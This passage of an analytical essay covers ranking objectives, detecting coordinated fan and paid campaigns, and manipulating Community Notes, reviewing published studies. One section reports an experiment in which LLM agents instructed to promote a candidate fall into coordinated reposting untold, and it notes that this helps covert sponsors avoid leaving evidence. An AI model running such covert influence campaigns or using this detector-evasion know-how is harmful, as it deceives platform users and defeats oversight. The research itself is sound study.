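$$P(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{P(A=1\mid V=0)}$$

Suppose people value half of all notifications, as the paper initially assumes, and press the button on 2% of all notifications. They must then press it on 4% of the ones they don't value. If people who reply press it only 0.2% of the time, 5% of replies come from dissatisfied users, so a reply indicates value with 95% probability.

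The assumption behind this formula fails in practice, because people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. If those who open one press the button 5% of the time, the formula gives 1 − 5/4, a negative probability. The researchers' simplest model, which treated the actions as unrelated once value was known, produced negative probabilities for almost every action. A second model accounted for actions that must come before others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. This removed most of the negative probabilities, but most actions then appeared to make value less likely. The researchers corrected that by letting the rate of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification.

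They fitted the fuller model to three days of Twitter data. With it, they estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 93% after a reply and 95% after spending more than 12 seconds on the tweet. An operator could use such estimates instead of hand-chosen weights and update them as behaviour changes.

Milli, Belli and Hardt list five kinds of evidence for judging a measurement: evidence about its content, people's reasons for acting, the relations among the actions, its agreement with other measures, and the consequences of using it. They mainly tested the relations among actions, and did not report whether the new measure gave anyone better recommendations.

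The paper warns against using Twitter's Favorite button as the anchor because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. A fan campaign would add another reason, promoting a singer. This would cause trouble because the model estimates what a like means on average, so it would give the 10,000 fans' likes the same weight as ordinary users' likes.

A negative anchor can be manipulated too, because fans can press "See less often" on a rival's song. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often use such controls to influence what others see. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, and some have explored giving each user a trust score.

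### What Twitter users said they wanted

To show that engagement was a loose proxy for users' preferences even before any campaign manipulated it, researchers can compare what people say they want with what the platform shows them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

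The engagement-based tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their opponents after seeing these tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection to the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore predicted stated preferences only weakly overall, and it pointed in the wrong direction for political tweets.

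Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

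The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Still, the main comparison covers tweets that people could have seen on Twitter, and chronological order controls for whom they chose to follow.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the mismatch depends on which actions the platform counts. It compared the values that 715 American users professed, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking promoted from among those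 posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the fit for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's own likes and reposts matched their values much better than their replies did. In code published in 2023, Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Putting more weight on likes might therefore bring the feed closer to what people say they care about, though the evidence on individual actions comes from only 149 participants. The change would also increase the weight of an action that fan organisers request.

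The finding about replies fits poorly with the 93% that the earlier model gave them. The two studies define value differently, and one covers notifications while the other covers the main feed. Someone who enjoys an argument may reply to a post that offends them and never press "See less often".

Other ways of asking people what they want also produce different feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled the engagement-maximising order even less than random feeds did. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. When a structured manual method replaced the interview, they were almost evenly split.

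### Four targets for one song

The operator in the song example could choose among several targets, and the 10,000 participants could influence each of them in some way.

| Ranking target | What the 10,000 can still move | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | The whole count, especially with repeat plays | Totals from the log | Cheap to run, but rewards turnout |
| Predicted engagement for each viewer | What the model learns about the song and its likely audience | Each user's history | Large models, and no shared chart |
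| Stated preferences from surveys | Their own answers, and the data used to predict missing answers | Many answers for each song | Interruptions and slow results |
| Ratings from people who verifiably played the song | The whole rating, since they all played it | Records of plays or purchases | Leaves out people who heard it elsewhere |

Ranking by predicted engagement makes a group's size less useful. If the 10,000 all like the same kind of pop, their clicks mostly lead the model to recommend the song to similar listeners, and a jazz fan may never see it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's playlist experiments showed that clever placement can still work.

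Platforms have a commercial reason to keep this target. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

A survey gives campaigners less influence if the operator chooses at random whom to ask. Suppose one in a thousand of a site's 10 million listeners is a campaigner, and the site plays the song to a random sample of listeners and asks whether they liked it. If every campaigner in the sample answers and only 2% of the others do, campaigners still supply just under 5% of the answers.

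That protection disappears if the operator samples plays instead of people. If each campaigner plays the song 50 times and 10,000 other listeners play it once each, campaigners account for 98% of the plays and will get nearly all the surveys.

Surveys also produce very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asks a question on about 0.5% of video views. Users answer fewer than 2% of the questions, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. Estimating a song's approval to within five percentage points takes about 385 answers. At Kuaishou's rates, that would take nearly 4 million views, which most new songs never get.

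Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers people would have given. One company told the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained roughly 4% of the variation. Such models usually take engagement as an input, so the fans' likes can still affect the ranking even though the predictions were meant to replace them.

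The question's wording matters as well. Several people at the workshop had seen large differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" Asking "Did you enjoy this song?" would probably produce a different chart from asking "Should more people hear it?", though the fans would answer yes to both.

Unlike the other targets, a private survey could separate versions A and B. A paid listener who dislikes the song might say so if the agency had paid only for a stream and a like. An agency that knew about the survey could pay for good answers too, but it would have to instruct all 10,000 people because it wouldn't know whom the site would ask.

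Verified experience doesn't distinguish the fans from the paid crowd, since everyone in both versions streamed the song. It works better against rival fans who give the song one star without playing it, because they would at least have to play it first.

A verification rule also affects which opinions the operator hears. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures that respondents have seen some of it, but people who leave sooner never get to say that they disliked it. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta that appeared at random, whether or not people had skipped the video.

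### Trials that changed the objective

Several companies have recently tested rankings that use survey answers as well as clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test with more than 10 million users of Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asked a random selection of users how well a video matched their interests. It trained a small model to predict the answers, then modestly boosted videos with high predicted ratings and demoted those with low ones. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%.

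Kuaishou's trial had smaller effects. The company kept the survey data in a separate part of its model so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch times wouldn't swamp it. It tested the new ranking for seven days on 5.1% of its traffic, in two parts of its service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

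Bakhshi and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts. In a 14-day test, ranking posts partly by predicted answers improved engagement, retention and content quality. The question measures what the company wants at least as directly as what users value.

These results weaken the objection that a platform will lose its audience if it takes account of what people say in surveys. But all three trials kept an engagement-based ranking and added survey predictions to it. Meta and Kuaishou also measured success partly with the same survey question whose answers their models had learned to predict. Better answers to that question show that the system improved the measure it was targeting, but they are weaker evidence that people were better off.

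Short trials can also mislead. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from a group of users' feeds, and those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

The results were less encouraging in an outside trial by Stray and colleagues. The five alternative rankings they tested slightly reduced political hostility, but people in those groups also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge. Users may not enjoy a ranking built around an objective that researchers consider better than the platform's.

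None of these trials included an organised campaign, so they can't show whether the new targets resist one. Surveys may have avoided much organised gaming so far because few people know that the answers affect rankings. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already using surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use as "far from pervasive". If surveys become common, fan organisers will have a reason to add survey answers to their daily instructions.

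### When turnout is the point

Better personal recommendations can also make it harder to see what other people like. Meta lists a reduction in "generic popularity based" recommendations as a benefit of its new model. That suits a listener who wants something to her taste, but not one who wants to know what the rest of the country is playing. If everyone sees a different list, a campaign has no shared first place to capture, but outsiders will also find it harder to notice when a campaign succeeds.

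A more basic objection is that organised effort is sometimes what people want to measure. A petition's organisers want to show how many people care enough to sign, and finding those people is part of the work. A random survey would instead measure whether the public agrees. Ten thousand residents who want a hospital kept open could lose such a survey to millions of people who live elsewhere and have no view. Similarly, the sponsor of a contest that rewards the most devoted fans wants to measure their organised effort.

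This objection is consistent with the measurement approach, which requires the designer to decide what to value before choosing the data. For a petition, the number of signatures is a good measure if each person signs only once, though paid signatures would still distort it.

A song chart is harder to classify because people use it both as a record of what others played and as a guide to what they might enjoy. An operator could publish a most-played list and a separate list based on the answers of randomly chosen people who had just heard each song for the first time.

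## Can behaviour data separate genuine from directed coordination?

An operator that keeps a most-played list still has to decide whether version B's streams belong on it. In the song example, no software can use the log to remove only the campaigns that a hidden sponsor directs, because versions A and B leave the same log.

Real campaigns seldom match so exactly. Fans may have played the singer for years and go on playing her afterwards, while paid listeners may never have heard of her and leave when the money stops. In practice, then, it matters how often covert and open campaigns leave different logs. The size of that difference puts a ceiling on every detector:

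$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{covert})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{open})\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_{x}\big|P(x\mid\text{covert})-P(x\mid\text{open})\big|$$

The left side is the share of covert campaigns a detector flags minus the share of open ones it flags. On the right, x ranges over every log a campaign could leave. Suppose 70% of covert campaigns and 40% of open ones make most of their plays within five minutes. A detector that flags this pattern catches 70% of covert campaigns and wrongly flags 40% of open ones. No rule based only on this pattern can produce a gap of more than 30 points between the two rates. Using other traces can increase the maximum gap, but only if covert and open campaigns also differ in those traces.

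To measure the overlap, researchers need campaigns whose organisers they already know, and they have few of those.

### From shared actions to a cluster

Most detectors look for accounts that behave alike. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 125 papers on coordinated behaviour and described a sequence of steps that most methods follow with small variations.

The analyst chooses a set of accounts, often the most active ones, and lists the actions that any two of them share. On X this is usually reposting the same post, and on a music service it could be playing the same song. Many analysts count a shared action only if both accounts performed it within a set time of each other, and the published windows range from one second to more than a week. Looser human activity tends to need longer windows than tightly run operations do.

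Software then works out how similar each pair of accounts is. Many methods give rare items more weight, because two people who share an obscure song have more in common than two people who share a hit. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, give item j the weight

$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

where N is the number of accounts and n_j is the number that used the item. They multiply this weight by the number of times each account used the item, then compare the two accounts' lists by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

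Among 10,000 accounts, a hit that 5,000 people played has a weight of about 1.1, and a song that ten people played has a weight of about 6.9. Suppose two people each play one hit and one obscure song. Their similarity is 0.02 if they share only the hit and 0.98 if they share only the obscure song.

Next, the analyst picks a threshold, deletes the links below it, and runs an algorithm that finds groups of closely linked accounts. Mannocci and colleagues complain that researchers usually choose the threshold arbitrarily, and that one that works on one dataset may not work on another. A threshold that is too low groups together people who merely have similar tastes, while one that is too high keeps only the most synchronised accounts and misses looser campaigns.

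Finally, somebody has to judge what each cluster is, because a cluster shows only that some accounts behaved alike. The survey treats authenticity, harm and orchestration (how planned the actions are) as separate properties. Protesters who hid their identities during the Arab Spring were inauthentic but, according to the survey, largely harmless, while open hate groups are authentic and harmful. A fan club with written instructions may be better orchestrated than a low-budget covert operation.

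The available measures match these properties poorly. Researchers have mostly judged authenticity with software that estimates whether an account is automated, and the paid listeners in version B would pass because they are people. The usual signs of orchestration are dense links and close timing, which the fans in version A also produce. Mannocci and colleagues describe authentic, harmless and spontaneous coordination as "completely unstudied". Researchers therefore know a good deal about the patterns that state propaganda produces but very little about those that ordinary enthusiasm produces, and they would need to know both to estimate how often a detector wrongly flags people.

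### How much similarity is surprising?

Two people who use a platform all day will have many popular items in common by chance. Silva and colleagues simulate how much similarity chance would produce. They randomly assign items to accounts many times, keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity roughly the same, and count how often a random pair is at least as similar as the real one.

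Correcting for chance similarity can reverse a conclusion. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, so an analyst using a fixed threshold would have treated them alike. But chance produced that much similarity less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

Silva and colleagues did this for reposts, hashtags and links, and multiplied the resulting probabilities so that several mildly odd overlaps could together produce a strong signal. They tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that platforms had attributed to state actors, comparing the operation accounts with others that discussed related topics at the time. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen operation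 account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

Scores varied widely around that average. The same version scored 1.0 on one Venezuelan operation and 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. An operator facing a new campaign doesn't know which of these it will resemble.

The method also needs a long record. It scores an account only if the account used at least ten different items of one kind that other accounts also used, and about half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts fell short. The song campaign lasts an hour and involves one song, so the method would score none of the 10,000 participants in that log. When the method does score an account, a very small probability rules out only activity and popularity as explanations. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that shared interests may explain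 the rest, which is a serious gap if the accounts belong to fans.

A well-chosen comparison group can help separate genuine from directed coordination. Earlier researchers had reported that the covert operations of 13 states appeared to be cooperating with each other. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) checked this by comparing the operations with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics in the same period. Their data covered 26 campaigns from 16 countries.

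For reposts and replies, they calculated each account's suspicion score by multiplying the share of its activity that went to another state's accounts by the share of those accounts' posts it engaged with. An account that makes 20 reposts, ten of them from a campaign with 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that makes 1,000 reposts, ten of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, scores 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. This prevents a few hyperactive accounts from being mistaken for an alliance.

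They then tested whether the operations' scores were higher than ordinary users' scores, and did the same for similarities in what accounts posted. None of the 197 tests gave a statistically significant result. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed closely linked to Qatar in the raw totals, but chance would produce a difference at least as large about half the time (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies). Ordinary users left traces that were just as strong, so these traces aren't evidence that states worked together, though some may have.

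A music service could use this idea by comparing the accounts in a suspected campaign with fans of similar singers in the week of a new release. If it compared them with average listeners instead, almost any fan club would appear to be manipulating the rankings.

### Campaigns the detector has not seen

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) was an early test of whether a detector trained on some campaigns could recognise others. It used ten campaigns from Twitter's archive of suspected state-backed operations. The comparison data were tweets from members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and a random set of users. Politicians made a good test because they routinely coordinate in the open.

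The researchers built networks from six kinds of behaviour, such as retweeting each other or using the same hashtag within a minute, and summarised each network's size and connectedness in seven numbers. A standard classifier learned from the resulting 42 numbers. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of real campaigns that the detector catches:

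$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 when it had trained on earlier activity by the same campaigns and communities. On campaigns and communities it hadn't seen, the best F1 was 0.71. Recall was still 0.88, but precision fell to 0.60, so four in ten flags were on legitimate groups.

Some of the false alarms had an obvious cause. The classifier flagged members of Congress as a covert operation when they reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address, and did the same to British MPs when they posted about Remembrance Sunday. But of the ten days with the most false alarms, the researchers could link only three to an event. The other seven were fairly quiet days with a mixture of behaviours.

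The test is six years old, and detectors now combine more kinds of evidence, but the uneven results of Silva and colleagues suggest that the underlying difficulty remains. Vargas and colleagues found that each campaign had its own style, so a detector trained on one campaign was of little use in detecting the next.

Their precision of 0.60 also depended on how common campaigns were in the test. A quarter of the groups in the training mix were covert operations. When the researchers reduced this to a tenth, the corresponding precision was 0.28. Having fewer campaigns to learn from probably hurt the classifier, but a rough calculation from the first results suggests that rarity alone would have reduced precision to about 0.33.

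### Most flags can be wrong

The same arithmetic applies to any platform. Suppose a platform finds 1,000 coordinated groups, of which 50 are covert and 950 are legitimate. Its detector catches 90% of the covert groups and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 45 covert groups and 95 legitimate ones, so only about a third of its 140 flags are correct.

In general, if a share π of groups is covert and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the others, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

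$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

With s at 90% and f at 10%, the result changes a great deal with π:

| Covert groups per 1,000 | Covert groups flagged | Legitimate groups flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 250 | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

If a detector flags 90% of covert groups and 10% of legitimate ones, 90% of its flags will be correct in a test with equal numbers of each. On a platform where only one group in twenty is covert, about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. To make 90% of flags correct there, the detector would have to flag only about 0.5% of legitimate groups while still flagging 90% of covert ones.

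Whether a precision of a third is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged groups. Investigators who had to check 140 groups instead of 1,000 would save most of their time and still see 45 of the 50 covert ones. If the platform deleted every flagged group, it would punish about two honest groups for each dishonest one. A ranking operator could instead quietly discount the flagged groups' votes. That would do less damage to each honest group, but the group might never learn of the mistake and so couldn't contest it. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, list false positives, the silencing of activists and opaque enforcement among the main ethical risks of this kind of detection.

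No platform knows its own value of π, but a platform can estimate it by investigating a random sample of coordinated groups, including some that the detector did not flag.

### Pop fans in the election data

Data from the 2022 US midterm elections give some idea of who turns up when researchers search for coordination. In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) studied tweets that an earlier project had collected with election-related search terms. From the week of the vote, they kept the 73,097 accounts that had retweeted at least 20 tweets.

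For each account, the researchers found the three others with the most similar retweets and scored the strength of each match from 0 to 1. A conventional significance test would have counted nearly every account as coordinated. They instead noticed that the scores formed two peaks, a large one of weak matches and a small one of strong matches. They treated accounts with a match of at least 0.67 as candidates for coordination, and separately grouped all the accounts by their retweets.

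| Main subject of the cluster | Accounts | Coordination candidates | Candidates as a share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTS and other K-pop | 9,652 | 1,212 | 12.6% |
| Right-leaning politics | 20,965 | 424 | 2.0% |
| Left-leaning politics, with many Taylor Swift fans among the candidates | 12,764 | 381 | 3.0% |
| Left-leaning politics, more partisan | 29,278 | 258 | 0.9% |

A little over half of the candidates (1,212 of 2,275) were in the K-pop cluster. Two American music awards were taking votes on Twitter at about that time, and fans openly asked each other for set numbers of retweets and replies. Much of the coordinated activity in the third cluster was also award voting, for Taylor Swift. Her fans urged each other to "Vote Red", meaning her album *Red*. Software that analyses only the words could easily misclassify this as support for the Republicans.

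The K-pop candidates posted the same kind of material as the other fans around them, but with more overlap. Axelrod and Paolillo suspect that some were coordinated actors gaming the awards alongside people who had organised themselves. They may be right, but they had no information about who ran or paid the accounts, and a group of especially keen fans would look the same. Their results show that a search for political manipulation can return mostly music fans even in election data, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all coordination on Twitter came from pop fans.

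Studies of political campaigns find a similar mixture. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identifies 11 coordinated groups in posts about the war, most of them engaged in advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian organising. False or contested claims came mainly from a few groups. The paper recommends that platforms suspend or lower the ranking of only those coordinated groups that spread such claims. This would spare most activists, but somebody would have to judge the content of posts. The approach would not work for a chart, because streams and likes contain no claims to check.

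Repetitive behaviour isn't reliable evidence of automation either. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) examined accounts that kept posting a mushroom emoji across Reddit. It concluded that the posts came largely from people imitating each other as a running joke, though many users thought bots were responsible. According to a summary of the paper, the data included 9,728 comments and 155 accounts, and 83.2% of the accounts had posted the mushroom ten times or fewer. The forum with the most mushrooms was one that users had set up to oppose them.

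Detectors can also miss real campaigns. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) tries to identify campaigns from changes in accounts' behaviour over time. Accounts in two campaigns, which Twitter's archive links to Venezuela and Uganda, differed much less from ordinary users than those in other campaigns. The paper notes that detection is especially hard when a campaign employs actual humans, as version B does. Because a platform can archive only the campaigns it has caught, the archives that researchers use to train and test detectors may be missing the operations that are hardest to distinguish from fans.

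### Starting from the ratings

In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) reverse the usual order by looking for distorted ratings before examining any account. They start with the ratings because a successful campaign has to change them somewhere.

The method takes the ratings in batches and compares each batch with the product's earlier ratings. The distance between the two is the average number of stars each rating would have to move to make them match. If a batch of 30 matches the product's history exactly and a campaign then turns six three-star ratings into five-star ones, the distance is 6 × 2/30 = 0.4 stars. Even honest batches differ a little from the past, so the method subtracts the distance that chance would produce on average. The remainder, d_t for batch t, is positive for batches that look distorted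 and can be negative for ordinary ones.

Only then does the method use the accounts' identities. Account u receives the score

$$S_u=\sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t$$

where a_{u,t} is the number of ratings it contributed to batch t. An honest reviewer's positive and negative amounts should roughly cancel over time. An account that takes part in one distorted batch after another accumulates a high score, even if each of its ratings is unremarkable.

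Guo and colleagues tested this by planting artificial campaigns in real Amazon reviews, changing six of the 30 ratings in each chosen batch to five stars. When each planted account took part once, the score couldn't separate those accounts from the historical reviewers (an AUC of 0.50). When each took part 16 times, the AUC rose to 0.80. A stricter test compared each planted account with a twin that had exactly the same activity in an unaltered copy of the data, so the score couldn't separate them just by detecting busy accounts. After eight appearances each, the AUC was 0.74.

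The method did worse in a search closer to what a platform would face. An investigator using the score to search about 1.68 million historical accounts would have had to check 5,144 on average to find half of the planted ones. Ranking accounts by number of reviews would have reduced this to 907, because eight reviews was unusually high. Agencies could defeat that ranking by using each account less often, but this would also weaken the new score and force them to pay for more accounts.

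The researchers caution that a high score shows that an account keeps appearing where ratings depart from their history, which doesn't establish coordination or intent. Fans who give every album by their favourite band five stars in its first hour will show the same pattern. The researchers also derive their own version of the identical-logs limit. If two groups' participation coincides with distorted batches in the same way, their scores have the same distribution and can't be used to distinguish them. Since the method relies on reused accounts, it excludes one-off campaigns, such as a single hour of paid streaming.

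The approach is still attractive for a review site, in a way the song example doesn't show, because an operator could discount a distorted batch of reviews, or delay counting it, without deciding which reviewers were to blame.

### Agents that fall into step

An experiment with AI agents casts doubt on whether even very tight coordination reveals a central plan. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents run by language models. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users.

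The researchers varied how much the ten operators knew, but never told them how to coordinate. In one condition, each operator knew only the goal. In another, each also knew who its teammates were. In the third, the operators held a private discussion every five rounds and received an agreed list of strategies.

| What the researchers measured among the ten operators | Shared goal only | Knew their teammates | Planned together |
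|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their reposts that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of possible links between them that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of what they reposted (0.11 for the other agents) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the first two measures, knowing their teammates affected the operators as much as holding meetings did. One agent explained that it would repost a message because several teammates already had, so the message might reach more people. Planning together led the operators to repost more of the same material, which a detector might pick up, but 0.31 and 0.35 are close, and both are far above the other agents' 0.11.

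The researchers gave all ten agents the same campaign to run and repeated each condition only three times. The experiment shows that agents with a shared goal can produce the traces of a plan without having one, but not whether agents or people without instructions would do the same. Fans probably would, since they already share a goal and recognise each other's names. A detector might then give a high score to a fan club that had never issued an instruction.

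The finding is useful to covert sponsors. An operator with ten agents wouldn't need to send them a timetable that somebody might intercept or leak, so the first instruction might be the only incriminating document.

### Evidence outside the logs

A platform holds data that outside researchers cannot see, such as records of devices and connections. These records may expose one person who runs 10,000 accounts from a rack of phones, but they are much less useful for detecting version B, in which 10,000 participants listen at home on their own phones.

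For that campaign, investigators would need documents, some of which prove more than others. A contract can show who the sponsor was, what it bought and whether it asked for secrecy. A bank transfer shows that money changed hands but not always what for. Leaked instructions may prove very little, because honest fan clubs write them too, but they are much stronger evidence if they come from the agency, promise a fee, or tell people not to mention who is paying.

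Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of payment, as reporters did in the Turning Point Action case. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview of recent research, describes how Poliakoff used employees' CVs to reconstruct the workings of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for covert influence campaigns. A CV can show what role someone had there, but it usually won't connect them to particular accounts.

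Investigators can also buy promotion to see which accounts deliver it. *Attentional DoS* (2026) mentions that Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer identified retweet bots by buying their services on a black market. A music service could release a test song, pay an agency to promote it and record which accounts streamed it. It would then know which streams were paid for without inferring this from their timing. The method works only on agencies that sell to strangers, and some of the accounts may belong to people who are also genuine fans of other singers.

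*Attentional DoS* also cites work by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues that identified campaigns by synchronised posts that the accounts deleted immediately afterwards. These deletions appear in the log and are more informative than timing alone, because ordinary supporters usually want their posts to stay up. However, agencies can stop deleting posts once they know that someone is looking, and this signal is unavailable for streams, which involve no posts.

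Outside evidence works best as a second stage. The imaginary detector flagged 140 groups, 45 of them covert. Suppose investigators find proof of undisclosed payment for 60% of the covert groups and wrongly believe they have found it for 1% of the honest ones. They would then act against 27 covert groups and about one honest one, so roughly 96% of their decisions would be correct, compared with 32% if they acted against every flagged group. But they would take no action against 23 of the 50 covert groups, 18 for lack of proof and five because the detector never flagged them.

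Investigators might need months to obtain evidence of payment, such as a contract, while a weekly chart closes in days. Platforms can't order banks to hand over records, sponsors can pay through intermediaries or in concert tickets, and a rival could forge a document. But a fan club accused of taking money can open its accounts or challenge the document. If the only evidence is a similarity score of 0.98, the club can do little to defend itself beyond saying that its members all like the same song.

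## Does bridging-based ranking hold up, and whom does it disadvantage?

Under a bridging rule, a fan club does not have to rebut a similarity score, but the rule relies on an estimate of how much an item's supporters usually disagree with one another. When this estimate fails, a small group's support may pass as broad agreement, or one community's sincere support may count for very little.

Researchers have mostly studied both questions using Community Notes. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the system with extra ratings and see what changes.

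### Passing as broad agreement

Selvam and colleagues (July 2026) calculated the smallest number of added ratings that would lift each of a set of real notes, all less than two weeks old, over the publication threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten more.

That figure assumes that the added raters can hold any viewpoint found among real users. With the narrower range that the researchers' simulated accounts reached, it was 7.0%. Among all notes below the threshold, including many already close to it, the figures were 31.6% with the full range and 27.2% with the narrower one. No note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. The system is vulnerable because it infers each user's viewpoint from ratings that the user chooses to give.

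The calculation covers only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. It also stops when a note is published, whereas a real note would then start to attract more ratings and might stop being shown. However, the search for the smallest number of ratings was approximate, so some notes may need even fewer.

The study assumes that one adversary controls every account. Organisers rarely have that much control over real volunteers, but an agency needs less control if it hires people who already disagree about most things.

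X has several defences against this. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and may drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The first two defences work best against an operator who reuses accounts, and are weaker against a single campaign. The first could also catch honest fans who often rate together.

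As a result of the research, X added a check based on ratings it solicits. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also asks a random sample of them to rate the note and calculates a second score from those ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. An operator can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X samples 1% of contributors, the operator needs about a hundred accounts for every one that ends up in the sample. Each account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier, which makes accounts the main expense.

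The same check limits the influence of a campaign made up of real people. If 10,000 of a million contributors belong to a campaign, they make up about 1% of a random sample, however varied their views are. But campaigners can undo much of this protection by responding more often than other people. If every campaigner in the sample answers and only 2% of the others do, the campaign supplies about a third of the answers.

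As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check can stop a note from being published, but it can't restore one that a crowd has voted down.

### Voting a good note down

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied suppression with simulated ratings because real raters' intentions are unknown. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings. Some raters marked down helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale but rated all other notes honestly.

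Once these raters made up about 5% of the total, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Fewer saboteurs were needed when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

X's filter for raters who often disagree with the results worked when there were few saboteurs. In a version of the simulation where saboteurs marked down helpful notes from both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because they were then influencing the results used to judge them.

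Unlike Selvam and colleagues, Truong and colleagues modelled the saboteurs as volunteers, so their result would apply to real people with one account each as well as to one operator with many. Reaching 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data would take more than 57,000 people. However, the simulation spread the saboteurs randomly across all the notes. A campaign that targeted a few notes could make up the same share of their raters with far fewer people.

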